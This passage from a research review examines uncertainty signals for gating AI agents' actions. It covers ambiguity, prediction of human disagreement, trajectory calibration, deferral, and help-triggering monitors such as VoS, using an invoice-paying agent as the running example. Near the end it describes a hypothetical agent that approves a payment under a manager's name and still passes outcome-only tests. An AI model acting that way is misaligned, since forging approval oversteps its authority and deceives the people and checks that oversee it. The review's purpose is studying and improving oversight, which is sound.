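|---|---|---|---|
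| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and Choi's score is the same in all three rows. The gain shows that asking "Which invoice?" settles the decision in the first row but doesn't help in the last. The last row still has a full bit of unexplained uncertainty. The clerks may be split over both invoices, or the agent may not know the rule that covers them. Methods based on readings of the question separate missing context from other sources of uncertainty, but the agent needs another signal to tell those other sources apart.

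The gain can also guide the choice of question. Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) have the model consider several clarifying questions, predict the user's possible replies, and ask the question with the largest expected gain. In robotics, Park and colleagues (2024) base the choice between asking and abstaining partly on whether the robot can carry out the request. When the robot is very uncertain about a request, it checks this first and asks for clarification only if it can.

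All of these estimates depend on which possibilities the model generates. If it leaves out the second Miller invoice, it computes a gain of zero and pays the first. The results on vague questions suggest that this would happen often if the model had to detect the ambiguity unprompted, although listing possible readings on request may be easier. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognized ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Current models are far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

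A probe on the model's activations might detect ambiguity without generating different readings of the question. *Why Don't You Know?* did not test probe scores, but its triplets provide the labels a probe needs because each question has a clear and a vague version. However, the vague versions are full of phrases like "that building" and "those tournaments", so a probe could reach a high AUROC just by recognizing this wording. A developer could check for this by placing the missing information earlier in the conversation. For example, "Pay that invoice" is clear if the agent has just received exactly one invoice, so a probe that detects ambiguity should give it a lower score.

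## Whether language models know how much people disagree

A gate that lets an agent act where people legitimately differ needs a model that can predict their disagreement. For the invoice without an order number, the model has to predict that half the clerks would pay, and that 50% must reflect a real split among clerks rather than the model's lack of information. Researchers have studied such predictions mostly with people who label texts, whose differences they call *human label variation*. They collect several people's answers to each item and compare the share who gave each answer with a model's prediction.

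### Getting a predicted spread out of a model

A developer can read the spread from the token probabilities in one pass. Sampling the model's answer repeatedly estimates the same numbers less precisely, since ten samples from an even split have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Both methods measure how often the model itself would pay, which matches the clerks only if the model still imitates them. The developer can also ask the model what percentage of clerks would pay.

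For chat models, asking for percentages seems to work best. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with sampling in 120 matched settings, using labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On texts that strongly divided people, the stated percentages were closer to the real shares in 98% of the settings, while sampling was better at predicting the majority's answer. The comparison favored percentages, though, because the prompt used for sampling was to give the most likely human label. A model that knows people split 60/40 should answer that prompt with the majority's label every time.

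*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also found that asking chat models for percentages worked better than using their token probabilities. It used token probabilities only for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

### How close the predictions come

The table compares four tests. Ni and colleagues asked models for percentages. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40 answers per comment from each model. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) computed eight uncertainty scores for survey questions without a right answer. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) had models continue a text by one word and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets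 of shares. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Task | Items | People per item | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, emotions, chatbot answers | 1,000 random texts in each of five sets | at least 4 | 8 to 671 billion parameters | correlation between predicted and actual variance | 0.10 to 0.37, by set |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 2,000 | 3 to 5 | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, two small open models | rank correlation between entropies | 0.20 to 0.24 |
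| Survey opinions | 38 | at least 5,079 | Llama and Mistral models | correlation between human and model uncertainty | at least 0.3 in most models for three of the eight scores |
| Next word | 2,687 contexts, part of them for testing | about 40 | GPT-2, Mistral-7B | total variation distance | 0.61 and 0.81 |

The models' uncertainty reflected human disagreement only weakly. With 38 survey questions, a correlation of 0.3 falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The best single uncertainty score in that test, the entropy over the ten most probable tokens, also matched human disagreement less closely in larger models.

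Ni and colleagues separately tested 200 divided texts from each set, on which the minority's share was between a third and a half. Always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these texts. Without examples in the prompt, the models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the set and the kind of model. The comparison unfairly favors the constant guess, because the texts had already been selected as divided. But a gate needs the model to identify divided texts itself, and the models often failed to do so.

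Training on several human answers per item helps models estimate how much people disagree. In the emotion test, a small classifier trained on the human labels reached a correlation of 0.47, about twice that of the much larger chat models. When Groot and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on all the words people had suggested, its distance from the human shares fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Training on the same passages with only the original next word left it at 0.81. Sixteen answers per context were enough to improve GPT-2 substantially. However, Mistral-7B did worse on questions with a single right answer after it was trained on the multiple suggestions.

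An agent has to predict choices more often than labels, and choices appear to be harder. *SimBench* combines 20 sets of human answers, including choices between gambles and responses to moral dilemmas. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly what share of people gave each answer, and 0 if it does no better than a uniform guess. Of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten scored below 0. The leading models predicted survey opinions better than they predicted choices.

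More recently, Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in 3,575 sentences that five people had labeled. They compared the models' answers with the human votes using a divergence that runs from 0 to 1. The divergence was 0.13 to 0.16 for the full probabilities and 0.26 to 0.30 when they kept only each model's top category. Recent models' probabilities therefore contain some information about how people split that the top category alone doesn't.

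### How training changes the spread

Developers train chat models to give responses that people prefer, which need not be the responses people would give themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out what this does to the spread. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r$ the reward derived from people's preferences and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty for straying from $\pi_0$, the ideal trained model is

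$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the original model correctly predicts that clerks split evenly between holding an invoice and paying it. The people who rate its answers prefer caution, so holding earns $2\beta$ more reward than paying. Training then raises the odds of holding by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The trained model holds 88% of the invoices, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53, although the clerks still split evenly. If the original model's probabilities match people's choices exactly, training on any reward that differs between options makes them match less well.

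Yuan and colleagues tested this by training models on human-written answers, weighting some answers more than others. These models gave unseen human answers lower probability than models trained with equal weights did. The drop occurred whether the extra weight went to popular, unpopular or random answers, so the unequal weighting caused it, not which answers people preferred.

Chat models can give much less varied answers than their base versions. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from each version of Qwen3-14B and grouped them by shared word pairs. The base version's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the chat version's into 3.6. Because the questions were factual and the grouping depended on wording, some of the lost variety was in wrong answers or phrasing.

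Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games, using the token probabilities of the available moves. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The chat model predicted better in games played only once (57 of 71 pairs) and in choices between lotteries (62 of 90). Shapira and colleagues conclude that chat training shifts predictions toward behavior that people approve of. This makes predictions better where people behave as textbooks predict, and worse where they retaliate or hold out because of what happened earlier. A clerk who has dealt with the same supplier for years is probably in a situation more like the repeated games.

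Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 13 pairs of base and chat models. Chat training improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and became a loss when the entropy of their answers exceeded about 80% of the maximum. This comparison mixes the effect of chat training with the effect of how the predictions were obtained, because the chat models stated percentages while the base models' token probabilities were read directly. Over all questions, the larger chat models still did better than their base versions. The narrowing therefore seems to affect what a chat model does more than what it can report, just as models that answered "heads" on every flip could still state a coin's odds.

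Training models to reason can also make them worse at predicting how much people disagree. Reasoning models learn largely from math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On texts that people labeled differently, the reasoning models predicted the share of people choosing each label more accurately in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Yet telling the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In 40 cases that the researchers read, the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the labeling guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds.

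In *SimBench*, extra reasoning changed scores little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0. These reasoning models date from the first half of 2025, and Wang and Li turned extra reasoning off in the models they tested. The effect may therefore differ in current models.

### Why people's answers differ

An agent can't tell whether paying is acceptable just by correctly predicting that 20% of clerks would pay. If those clerks care more about the supplier's goodwill or read the firm's policy differently, either choice may be legitimate. If they are careless, the agent shouldn't copy them. If they know that the goods have arrived, the agent should check the warehouse records.

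Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate some of these causes statistically in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In their model, a person's label depends on how that person reads the item, how ambiguous the item is for everyone, the person's stable habits, and momentary lapses, such as from fatigue. Separating these factors requires repeated judgments by the same people, so the study used 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had already labeled. The annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and explained why. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

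Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that deviated from the consensus. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns. When labels were compared with each annotator's own later verdict instead, the differences between items almost vanished, but large differences between annotators remained. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mostly from stable differences between people, not from random error. They concede that shared training or expertise could produce the same pattern. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how people vary.

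*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses known groups of annotators instead of repeated judgments. Its Bayesian model gives each group its own correct label for each item and estimates how often each annotator ignores that label. The model treats consistent differences between groups as real disagreement and scattered deviations as carelessness. In a simulation, 20% of annotators belonged to a minority, and each item had five labels. Older methods, which allow only one correct label per item, missed more of the minority's view as the groups disagreed on more items. *NUTMEG* recovered most of it, though its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of careless labels rose from 0 to 25%. The model assumes that everyone within a group would agree if they paid attention.

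Neither method detects when people know something the agent doesn't, because the annotators all worked from the same text. A firm could test for this by having clerks decide using only the file the agent receives. If they start asking about deliveries, or disagree about invoices they used to agree on, their earlier decisions depended on something the agent can't see.

### Why five labels are too few

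Most collections have about five labels per item. Suppose the clerks are evenly split over an invoice, and five of them, picked at random, decide it. All five will agree 6% of the time, four will agree 31% of the time, and they will split three to two the remaining 63% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 50% will appear to be wrong by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points if 40 clerks decide. The clerks will also look more united than they are, because the entropy of the five decisions will average 0.83 bits instead of 1.

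A few decisions on one invoice are also consistent with very different shares of clerks paying. Three payments and two holds have a 31% chance if clerks pay half of such invoices, and a 20% chance if they pay 80%. Errors in the observed shares average out over many invoices, so even two decisions per invoice can be enough to check a model overall. But a gate acts on one invoice at a time, so the error for that invoice remains.

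Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, note that the usual tests for two opposing camps are unreliable with around five raters. They propose a simpler index for ratings of how offensive a text is:

$$2\,\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

The index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half choose the high end, and 0 when no one chooses one of the ends. The models, trained on tens of thousands of ratings, predicted the variance of ratings with correlations of 0.29 to 0.45 and often underestimated the index when it was high.

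More options require more labels. Groot and colleagues split each context's roughly 40 human answers into two groups of about 20 and found an average distance of 0.44 between the groups. Much of the trained Mistral-7B's remaining distance of 0.50 could therefore be sampling noise, although a perfect model should score below 0.44 because the model's comparison used 40 answers on each side.

### Whose choice the agent should predict

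These tests all use the share of people who give each answer as the target. That suits an agent that stands in for the clerks, if the firm accepts whatever any of them would have done. An agent that works for one manager has to predict what that manager wants, so part of the variation across managers becomes epistemic uncertainty about its own manager.

Suppose managers decide to pay 70% of invoices that have no order number. The table shows three ways this can happen, with entropies in bits. "After asking" means the agent has learned how its own manager handles such invoices.

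| How managers decide | Entropy before asking | Entropy after asking | Removed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| each pays 70% of them | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| two thirds pay 95%, one third pay 20% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 70% always pay, 30% always hold | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

A survey that records one decision per manager finds a 70/30 split in every row. In the last row, an agent that knows this split exactly and pays every invoice acts against the wishes of 30% of the managers it might be working for, which it could have avoided by asking one question. An agent that imitates the population by paying at random 70% of the time does worse, acting against its manager's wishes 42% of the time.

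This changes which data a gate needs. If a model learns from pairs of decisions by *different* managers, the first decision doesn't help predict the second once the model has learned the 70/30 split. The method of Johnson and colleagues then assigns full confidence, and the agent acts without asking. If the pairs are decisions by the *same* manager on similar invoices, the first decision helps predict the second, so confidence drops and the agent asks.

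Knowing what group a person belongs to is a poor substitute for asking that person. When Hu and colleagues told five leading models a respondent group's age, religion or politics, the models scored 1 to 5 points lower than when they predicted the general population's answers. The largest drop, about 10 points, came from describing how religious people were. The questions were chosen because groups differed strongly on them, so the drop may be smaller on other questions.

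A person's answer can also change. In Chew and colleagues' data, a typical annotator later rejected roughly 7% of their own labels, although the estimate is imprecise. A gate should therefore treat a manager's reply as strong evidence of what the manager wants, but have the agent ask again before an unusually large payment.

### The model's error about the spread

The gate needs both the predicted share and an estimate of how far off that share is likely to be. None of these studies measures both the predicted spread and the model's own estimate of its error in predicting that spread for actions. Shapira et al. and Hu et al. include human choices but measure only how well the models predicted them. Johnson et al. compared estimated error with actual error for photographs, but not for the actions in their lake-crossing game.

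Disagreement between models could serve as the second number, but it partly tracks disagreement between people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models differ from one another much more on texts that divide human annotators. A gate that stops the agent whenever models disagree would therefore often stop it where people legitimately differ. Comparing the models' chosen labels instead of their probabilities exaggerates this problem, as it does for adapters.

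Moore and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, even for probabilities. They used dropout to create 30 versions of each model. In most models, how much an answer's probability varied between versions correlated with the share of people who chose it. This correlation may be simple arithmetic, as with the gradient score, because probabilities near zero vary less than those near 50%.

Researchers could test the second number on existing data. The lottery set that Shapira and colleagues used has 28 to 31 people's choices for each of 1,001 problems, so the share of people choosing an option has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A model could state the share it expects for each problem, and several adapters could predict the same quantity. Researchers could then check whether the adapters disagree more on problems where the model's error is larger, including among those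 on which people split about evenly.

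## Agents at work: whether uncertainty finds the steps where help matters

To handle an invoice, an agent opens the file, searches for the order, perhaps writes to the supplier, and then pays the invoice or holds it. A gate determines at which of these steps the agent stops for help, and stopping is worthwhile only if help at that step improves the outcome. Researchers have begun to measure whether it does, almost always with scores computed from the model's output.

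### Checking a single function call

Agents act by calling functions, which they do by writing a command such as "pay invoice 417" in a fixed format. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested which scores predict a wrong call. They used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and took requests from a public leaderboard, which counts a call as correct if it matches a reference. For some requests, the model had no suitable function, so the correct response was to make no call.

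The probability of the whole call was a better signal than semantic entropy over ten samples, with an average AUROC of 0.76 versus 0.72 on all the solvable requests combined. Treating calls as equal when they differ only in argument order raised semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.74. Drawing 30 samples or making the ten samples more random brought semantic entropy roughly level with call probability, but only on solvable requests and with ten to thirty times the computation.

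A fixed format leaves a model little freedom, and the tokens in these calls had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to ordinary factual questions. In one wrong call about a Rodin sculpture, a model added a year that didn't belong. The token "year" had a visibly lower probability than its neighbors, but semantic entropy did not detect the mistake because every sample contained it.

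A gate on call probability would be useful for requests that require several calls and a choice between functions. Holding back the most uncertain 30% of responses to such requests raised accuracy among the rest from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 responses, the gate stops about 11 of the 21 wrong ones, along with about 19 of the 79 right ones.

Ye and colleagues tested only output-based scores, not an ensemble or any other epistemic signal. Their test also favors output probability because each request has essentially one right call, whereas clerks may legitimately either pay or hold.

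### What changes over many steps

An early mistake changes what the agent reads afterward. If the agent opens the file of a different supplier with a similar name, it may be nearly certain of each later step and still pay the wrong firm.

Tools and people also add uncertainty. The warehouse database may be out of date, or a supplier's reply may be unclear. Lin and colleagues count this as a separate source of uncertainty because examining the model cannot reveal it. The agent can often reduce it by repeating a query or checking a second source.

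Some actions exist only to gather information. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that books flights. While it is unsure, it should ask about dates and budget, and it should book once the answers have settled the matter. They divide the uncertainty of a whole trajectory into the uncertainty of the user's request, of each action $a_i$, and of each reply $o_i$ from a tool or user:

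$$U(\text{trajectory})=U(\text{request})+\sum_i\big[\,U(a_i\mid\text{history})+U(o_i\mid a_i,\text{history})\,\big]$$

A total like this doesn't distinguish checking from guessing. Suppose the goods have arrived for half the invoices, and the clerks pay only those. An agent that pays at random has 1 bit of uncertainty per invoice, all in its action. An agent that looks up each delivery and then follows the clerks' rule has no uncertainty in its actions and 1 bit in the database's reply. The totals are equal, but only the agent that checks gets every invoice right. Oh and colleagues therefore call for measures that fall when an action gathers information. They also found that an agent's model estimates the uncertainty of replies poorly. In a customer service simulation, the probabilities it gave to users' messages differed markedly from those of the model that played the users.

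Most existing methods track only how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* describes two, SAUP and UProp. SAUP adds up the entropies of the steps, giving more weight to pivotal ones, so it is output-based. UProp uses mutual information to separate a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits from earlier steps. This mutual information is between steps and doesn't involve rival hypotheses about the clerks, so it doesn't measure ignorance of their rules.

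Agents also face the problem of several valid answers at almost every step. For example, it may not matter whether an agent first searches for the order or reads the supplier's email. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell whether high uncertainty at a step comes from missing knowledge or from several actions being valid.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated trajectory

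Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of completing a task, even when each confidence is calibrated, because the steps' outcomes can depend on each other. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task decided by one coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, 50% confidence in each is calibrated and multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

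An agent that states 95% confidence at every step of a 20-step task is calibrated if each step succeeds 95% of the time, but how many tasks it completes also depends on how the failures are related. If failures are independent, it completes 36% of its tasks. If all 20 steps depend on the same fact, such as whether it opened the right file, it completes 95%. If exactly one step goes wrong in every run, it completes none.

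Multiplication works only with the chance that each step succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*:

$$\Pr(\text{all steps succeed})=\prod_{t}\Pr(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds}\mid\text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

Lin and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A planner built into the simulation calculates how far the agent is from its goal, and they counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For an agent using Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no mistake, but the real figure was 62% because mistakes tended to occur in the same runs.

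Multiplying *stated* confidences can instead overestimate the chance that a whole chain is correct, because it compounds the overconfidence in each answer. When models answered chains of four unrelated questions, their average calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

### Stated confidence against the step number

A gate could avoid multiplication by asking the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a baseline that predicts success using only the number of steps taken so far. They used HotpotQA, where the agent searches articles to answer a question within six steps, and ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps. The last two columns of the table show the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

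| Task and model | Which ranked successes above failures better (AUROC) | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | stated confidence, slightly (0.59 vs. 0.56) | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | stated confidence (step number: 0.50) | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | step number (0.76 vs. 0.53) | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | step number (0.77 vs. 0.29) | +30.1 | +83.2 |

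Stated confidence didn't consistently beat the step number. The difference in the first row could be chance, and in the last row the agent was more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The only frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran only the short task, so the poor results on long tasks come from small open models.

All four models were overconfident at late steps, partly because successful runs finish early. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the HotpotQA runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the sixth. An agent that kept stating the same chance of success would therefore become overconfident as the run continued. The same pattern makes the step number a strong baseline on long tasks.

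Averaging over all steps hides an agent's overconfidence at late steps, because underconfidence at early steps offsets it. Qwen2.5-32B's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating these estimates on all steps together cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

In the ALFWorld runs, a gate would also have to act early. In runs with a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and stated confidence in the action at that step was about 85% for both models. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. But it completed the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps it had used to undo the mistake.

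### Predicting which runs will fail

Averaging token-level scores over a run predicts failure only weakly. Oh and colleagues tested this method and stated confidence with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, the customer service simulation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two subject areas. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a gate would have become less likely to intervene as the failing runs went wrong.

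The text of an agent's reasoning can contain a stronger signal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories* (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, ICML 2026) presents a method that needs no access to the agent's model. Another model compares pieces of the reasoning in pairs and judges which is more abstract. The method turns these judgments into a curve that shows how the agent moves between broad plans and small details. A classifier trained on the curves' shapes predicted a coding agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

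Using the classifier to discard poor attempts from a set of five by DeepSeek-V3.2 raised accuracy on olympiad science problems from 58.2% to 68.0%. Based on the reported figures, always picking a correct attempt when there was one would have reached about 83%. The classifier also did better than a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning. But the method gave negative results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on reasoning written by Qwen3-30B.

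The signal is a learned pattern in the agent's written output, not a measure of disagreement between hypotheses. An agent's reasoning may wander because it lacks knowledge or because it is exploring several good routes, and a "failed" label doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Deferring uncertain steps to a stronger model

A gate can escalate to a stronger model instead of a person. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model for most steps and a large one when the small model is unsure. The small model reasons and proposes an action. If the action's perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are on average, exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

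To choose the signal, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps by Qwen3-80B. Scores computed from the action predicted a bad step with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the same scores computed from the reasoning. Several scores that measure how much repeated samples differ did worse, at 0.55 to 0.58.

In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of tasks and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Using perplexity to choose about 15% of steps to defer to GPT-5.2 raised Qwen3-80B's completion rate to 80.8%. Deferring steps at random raised it to 77.0%, so about 70% of the gain came from calling the stronger model, regardless of which steps it took. Perplexity beat random deferral for every pair of models, usually by a few points.

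In ALFWorld, most of the calls for help that perplexity triggered came late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model growing less certain as a failing run goes further off course. If first mistakes usually come early, as they did for the agents of Lin and colleagues, much of this help comes after the first mistake. Perplexity is an output-based signal, and the comparison with random deferral doesn't show whether an epistemic signal would trigger calls sooner.

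### When help changes the outcome

A high risk of failure doesn't by itself justify stopping. An agent that has opened the wrong file can close it again, whereas an email sent to the wrong supplier can't be taken back. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the *intervention advantage*, the expected result if someone intervenes now minus the expected result if the agent continues:

$$A(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{intervene},h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{continue},h_t]$$

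Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and $U$ measures how well the task turns out.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this difference directly. They ran agents based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on 932 tasks each, taken from AppWorld (writing code to operate simulated apps), ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. For each of the 1,864 trajectories, they went back to every step except the last, inserted one message, and let the agent continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of help, which produced about 82,000 continuations:

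- *Reflection*: the agent's own model reviews its progress toward the goal.
- *Criticism*: a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected next step, or stays silent if it finds nothing wrong.
- *A stronger model*: DeepSeek-V4-Flash dictates the next action.
- *Memory*: an advisor reads the trajectory together with notes on the agent's typical failures and suggests what to do next.

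The researchers computed 14 output-based uncertainty signals at each step. Most are token probabilities and entropies. Four use pointwise mutual information, which compares an action's probability with and without the context. Despite its name, it doesn't measure disagreement between hypotheses. The last two come from P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own action is correct. The researchers left out methods that sample several answers at each step because they require more computation.

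The signals gave some indication of whether a run would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 signals from a completed run detected failures with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The signals were much worse at showing where help would be useful. Within failed runs, P(True) correlated most strongly with the benefit of memory-based help, but its median rank correlation was only 0.15.

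The signals that best detected failures were not the ones that best located the steps where help mattered. Li and colleagues ranked the signals on both tasks, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) located these steps most consistently, but it was among the weakest signals at detecting failures for Gemma, and for Qwen its detection AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing.

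Locating the agent's mistake also doesn't show where help matters most. In failed runs that help could rescue, the step that a judge marked as the first error usually lay in the last third, while the steps where help was most useful lay in the middle. Help gained less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. The best place to help also depends on the kind of help. Which runs were recoverable was moderately consistent across the four kinds, but their rankings of the steps within a run had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

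Help could also be harmful. Adding a help message at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help. AppWorld scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so the most harmful kind of help made nearly a third of these Qwen runs fail.

### A monitor with a limit on harm

Li and colleagues used the measured outcomes to train a monitor called VoS, which uses the 14 signals and the step number to estimate how much memory-based help would change the final score. It can run *online*, stepping in while the agent works, or *offline*, going back to an earlier step of a completed run.

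To limit harm, the monitor has a budget, which is the share of successful runs it may disturb. Suppose the training data contain 100 successful runs and the budget is 10%. For each run, the researchers note the highest value that the monitor estimated at any step, using a version of the monitor trained on other runs. They then set a threshold that only 10 of the 100 runs exceed, and the monitor steps in only when its estimate reaches that threshold. The researchers use the budget between 5% and 30% that gave the best score in training.

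Limiting how many successful runs are disturbed can determine whether help raises the overall success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs, and help rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts but ruins 14% of the successful ones. Helping every run lowers the success rate by 3.8 points. With the same help, a monitor that interrupts 40% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones raises it by 1.4 points. In the experiments, letting VoS disturb every successful run reduced its gain in nine of twelve settings.

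The limit is not guaranteed to hold, because the final monitor is trained on all the training runs and so differs slightly from the versions that set the threshold, and because new tasks may differ from the old ones. It also restricts only how many successful runs the monitor disturbs, not how much damage each disturbance does, though a firm would probably mind a wrong payment more than a wasted hour.

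VoS improved on the unaided agent in all twelve combinations of benchmark, model and mode, by 7.8 points on average. Almost half of the total gain came from the two combinations with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the average without them is 4.9 points. The table shows the online results in percent, alongside the best of five earlier methods that use uncertainty to decide when to trigger help.

| Benchmark and model | No help | Best earlier trigger | VoS |
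|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

VoS beat the best earlier trigger by an average of 2.9 points across both modes, but by only 1.2 points online. The online figures matter more for a gate, because an agent can go back to an earlier step in a simulation but not after a real payment. ReDAct's perplexity trigger, one of the five, gained an average of 3.2 points across the twelve settings with one call to a stronger model per run.

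Part of the gain comes from restarting a run from an earlier step, which can change the outcome even without advice. For Qwen on ALFWorld, subtracting this effect reduces the offline gain from 25.9 points to 17.3. Training the monitor on the measured value of help also mattered. Training it to predict failure instead lowered its offline result for Gemma on AppWorld from 73.4% to 69.3%, barely above the unaided agent's 69.0%.

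This training takes a lot of compute because it requires re-running the agent from every step, and Li and colleagues repeated it for each benchmark, agent and kind of help. It also needs token probabilities. Stated confidence, which any model can provide, was a poor substitute because Gemma's was 100% at 86% of its steps.

### What task success leaves out

These studies compared output-based scores with each other, with random deferral, or with the number of steps or the length of the reasoning. None compared an epistemic signal with an output-based one as a trigger, so nobody has shown whether gating on epistemic uncertainty improves an agent's work.

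Epistemic uncertainty may perform differently from output-based signals, because output entropy can be high at steps where help adds nothing. For example, an agent may be able to search for the order or read the email first and succeed either way. Such steps may be one reason output-based signals locate the helpful steps so poorly, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Their two agents have open weights, so researchers could train several adapters for each, compute the adapters' mutual information at the same steps, and check whether it predicts the measured value of help better than the 14 signals do.

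Even a positive result would be about task success, not about whether the agent did what a person would have done. AppWorld's tests mostly check the final state of the apps. An agent that gets an overdue invoice paid by approving it under a manager's name might pass such a test, although no clerk would do this. An agent can also do what a careful clerk would do and fail because the supplier never replies. A monitor trained on success is trained to prevent the supplier's silence if it can, but not to stop the false approval.

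The pessimistic imitator's guarantee applies to false approvals, since it limits how often an agent does something its demonstrator never would. Testing a gate for false approvals requires human decisions at the agent's own steps. The re-run method makes these decisions easier to collect because it can restore a simulated office to the same state as often as needed. Researchers could restore the state just before each payment, have two people independently decide what to do, and then check whether the gate stops the agent where its predictions differ most from their choices.

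## Handing decisions to people: thresholds, costs and experience in use

When a gate stops an agent, it creates work for someone else. If the agent has a question about an invoice, for example, a supervisor spends a few minutes answering it, the supplier waits for payment, and the answer may be careless.

### When a question is worth its cost

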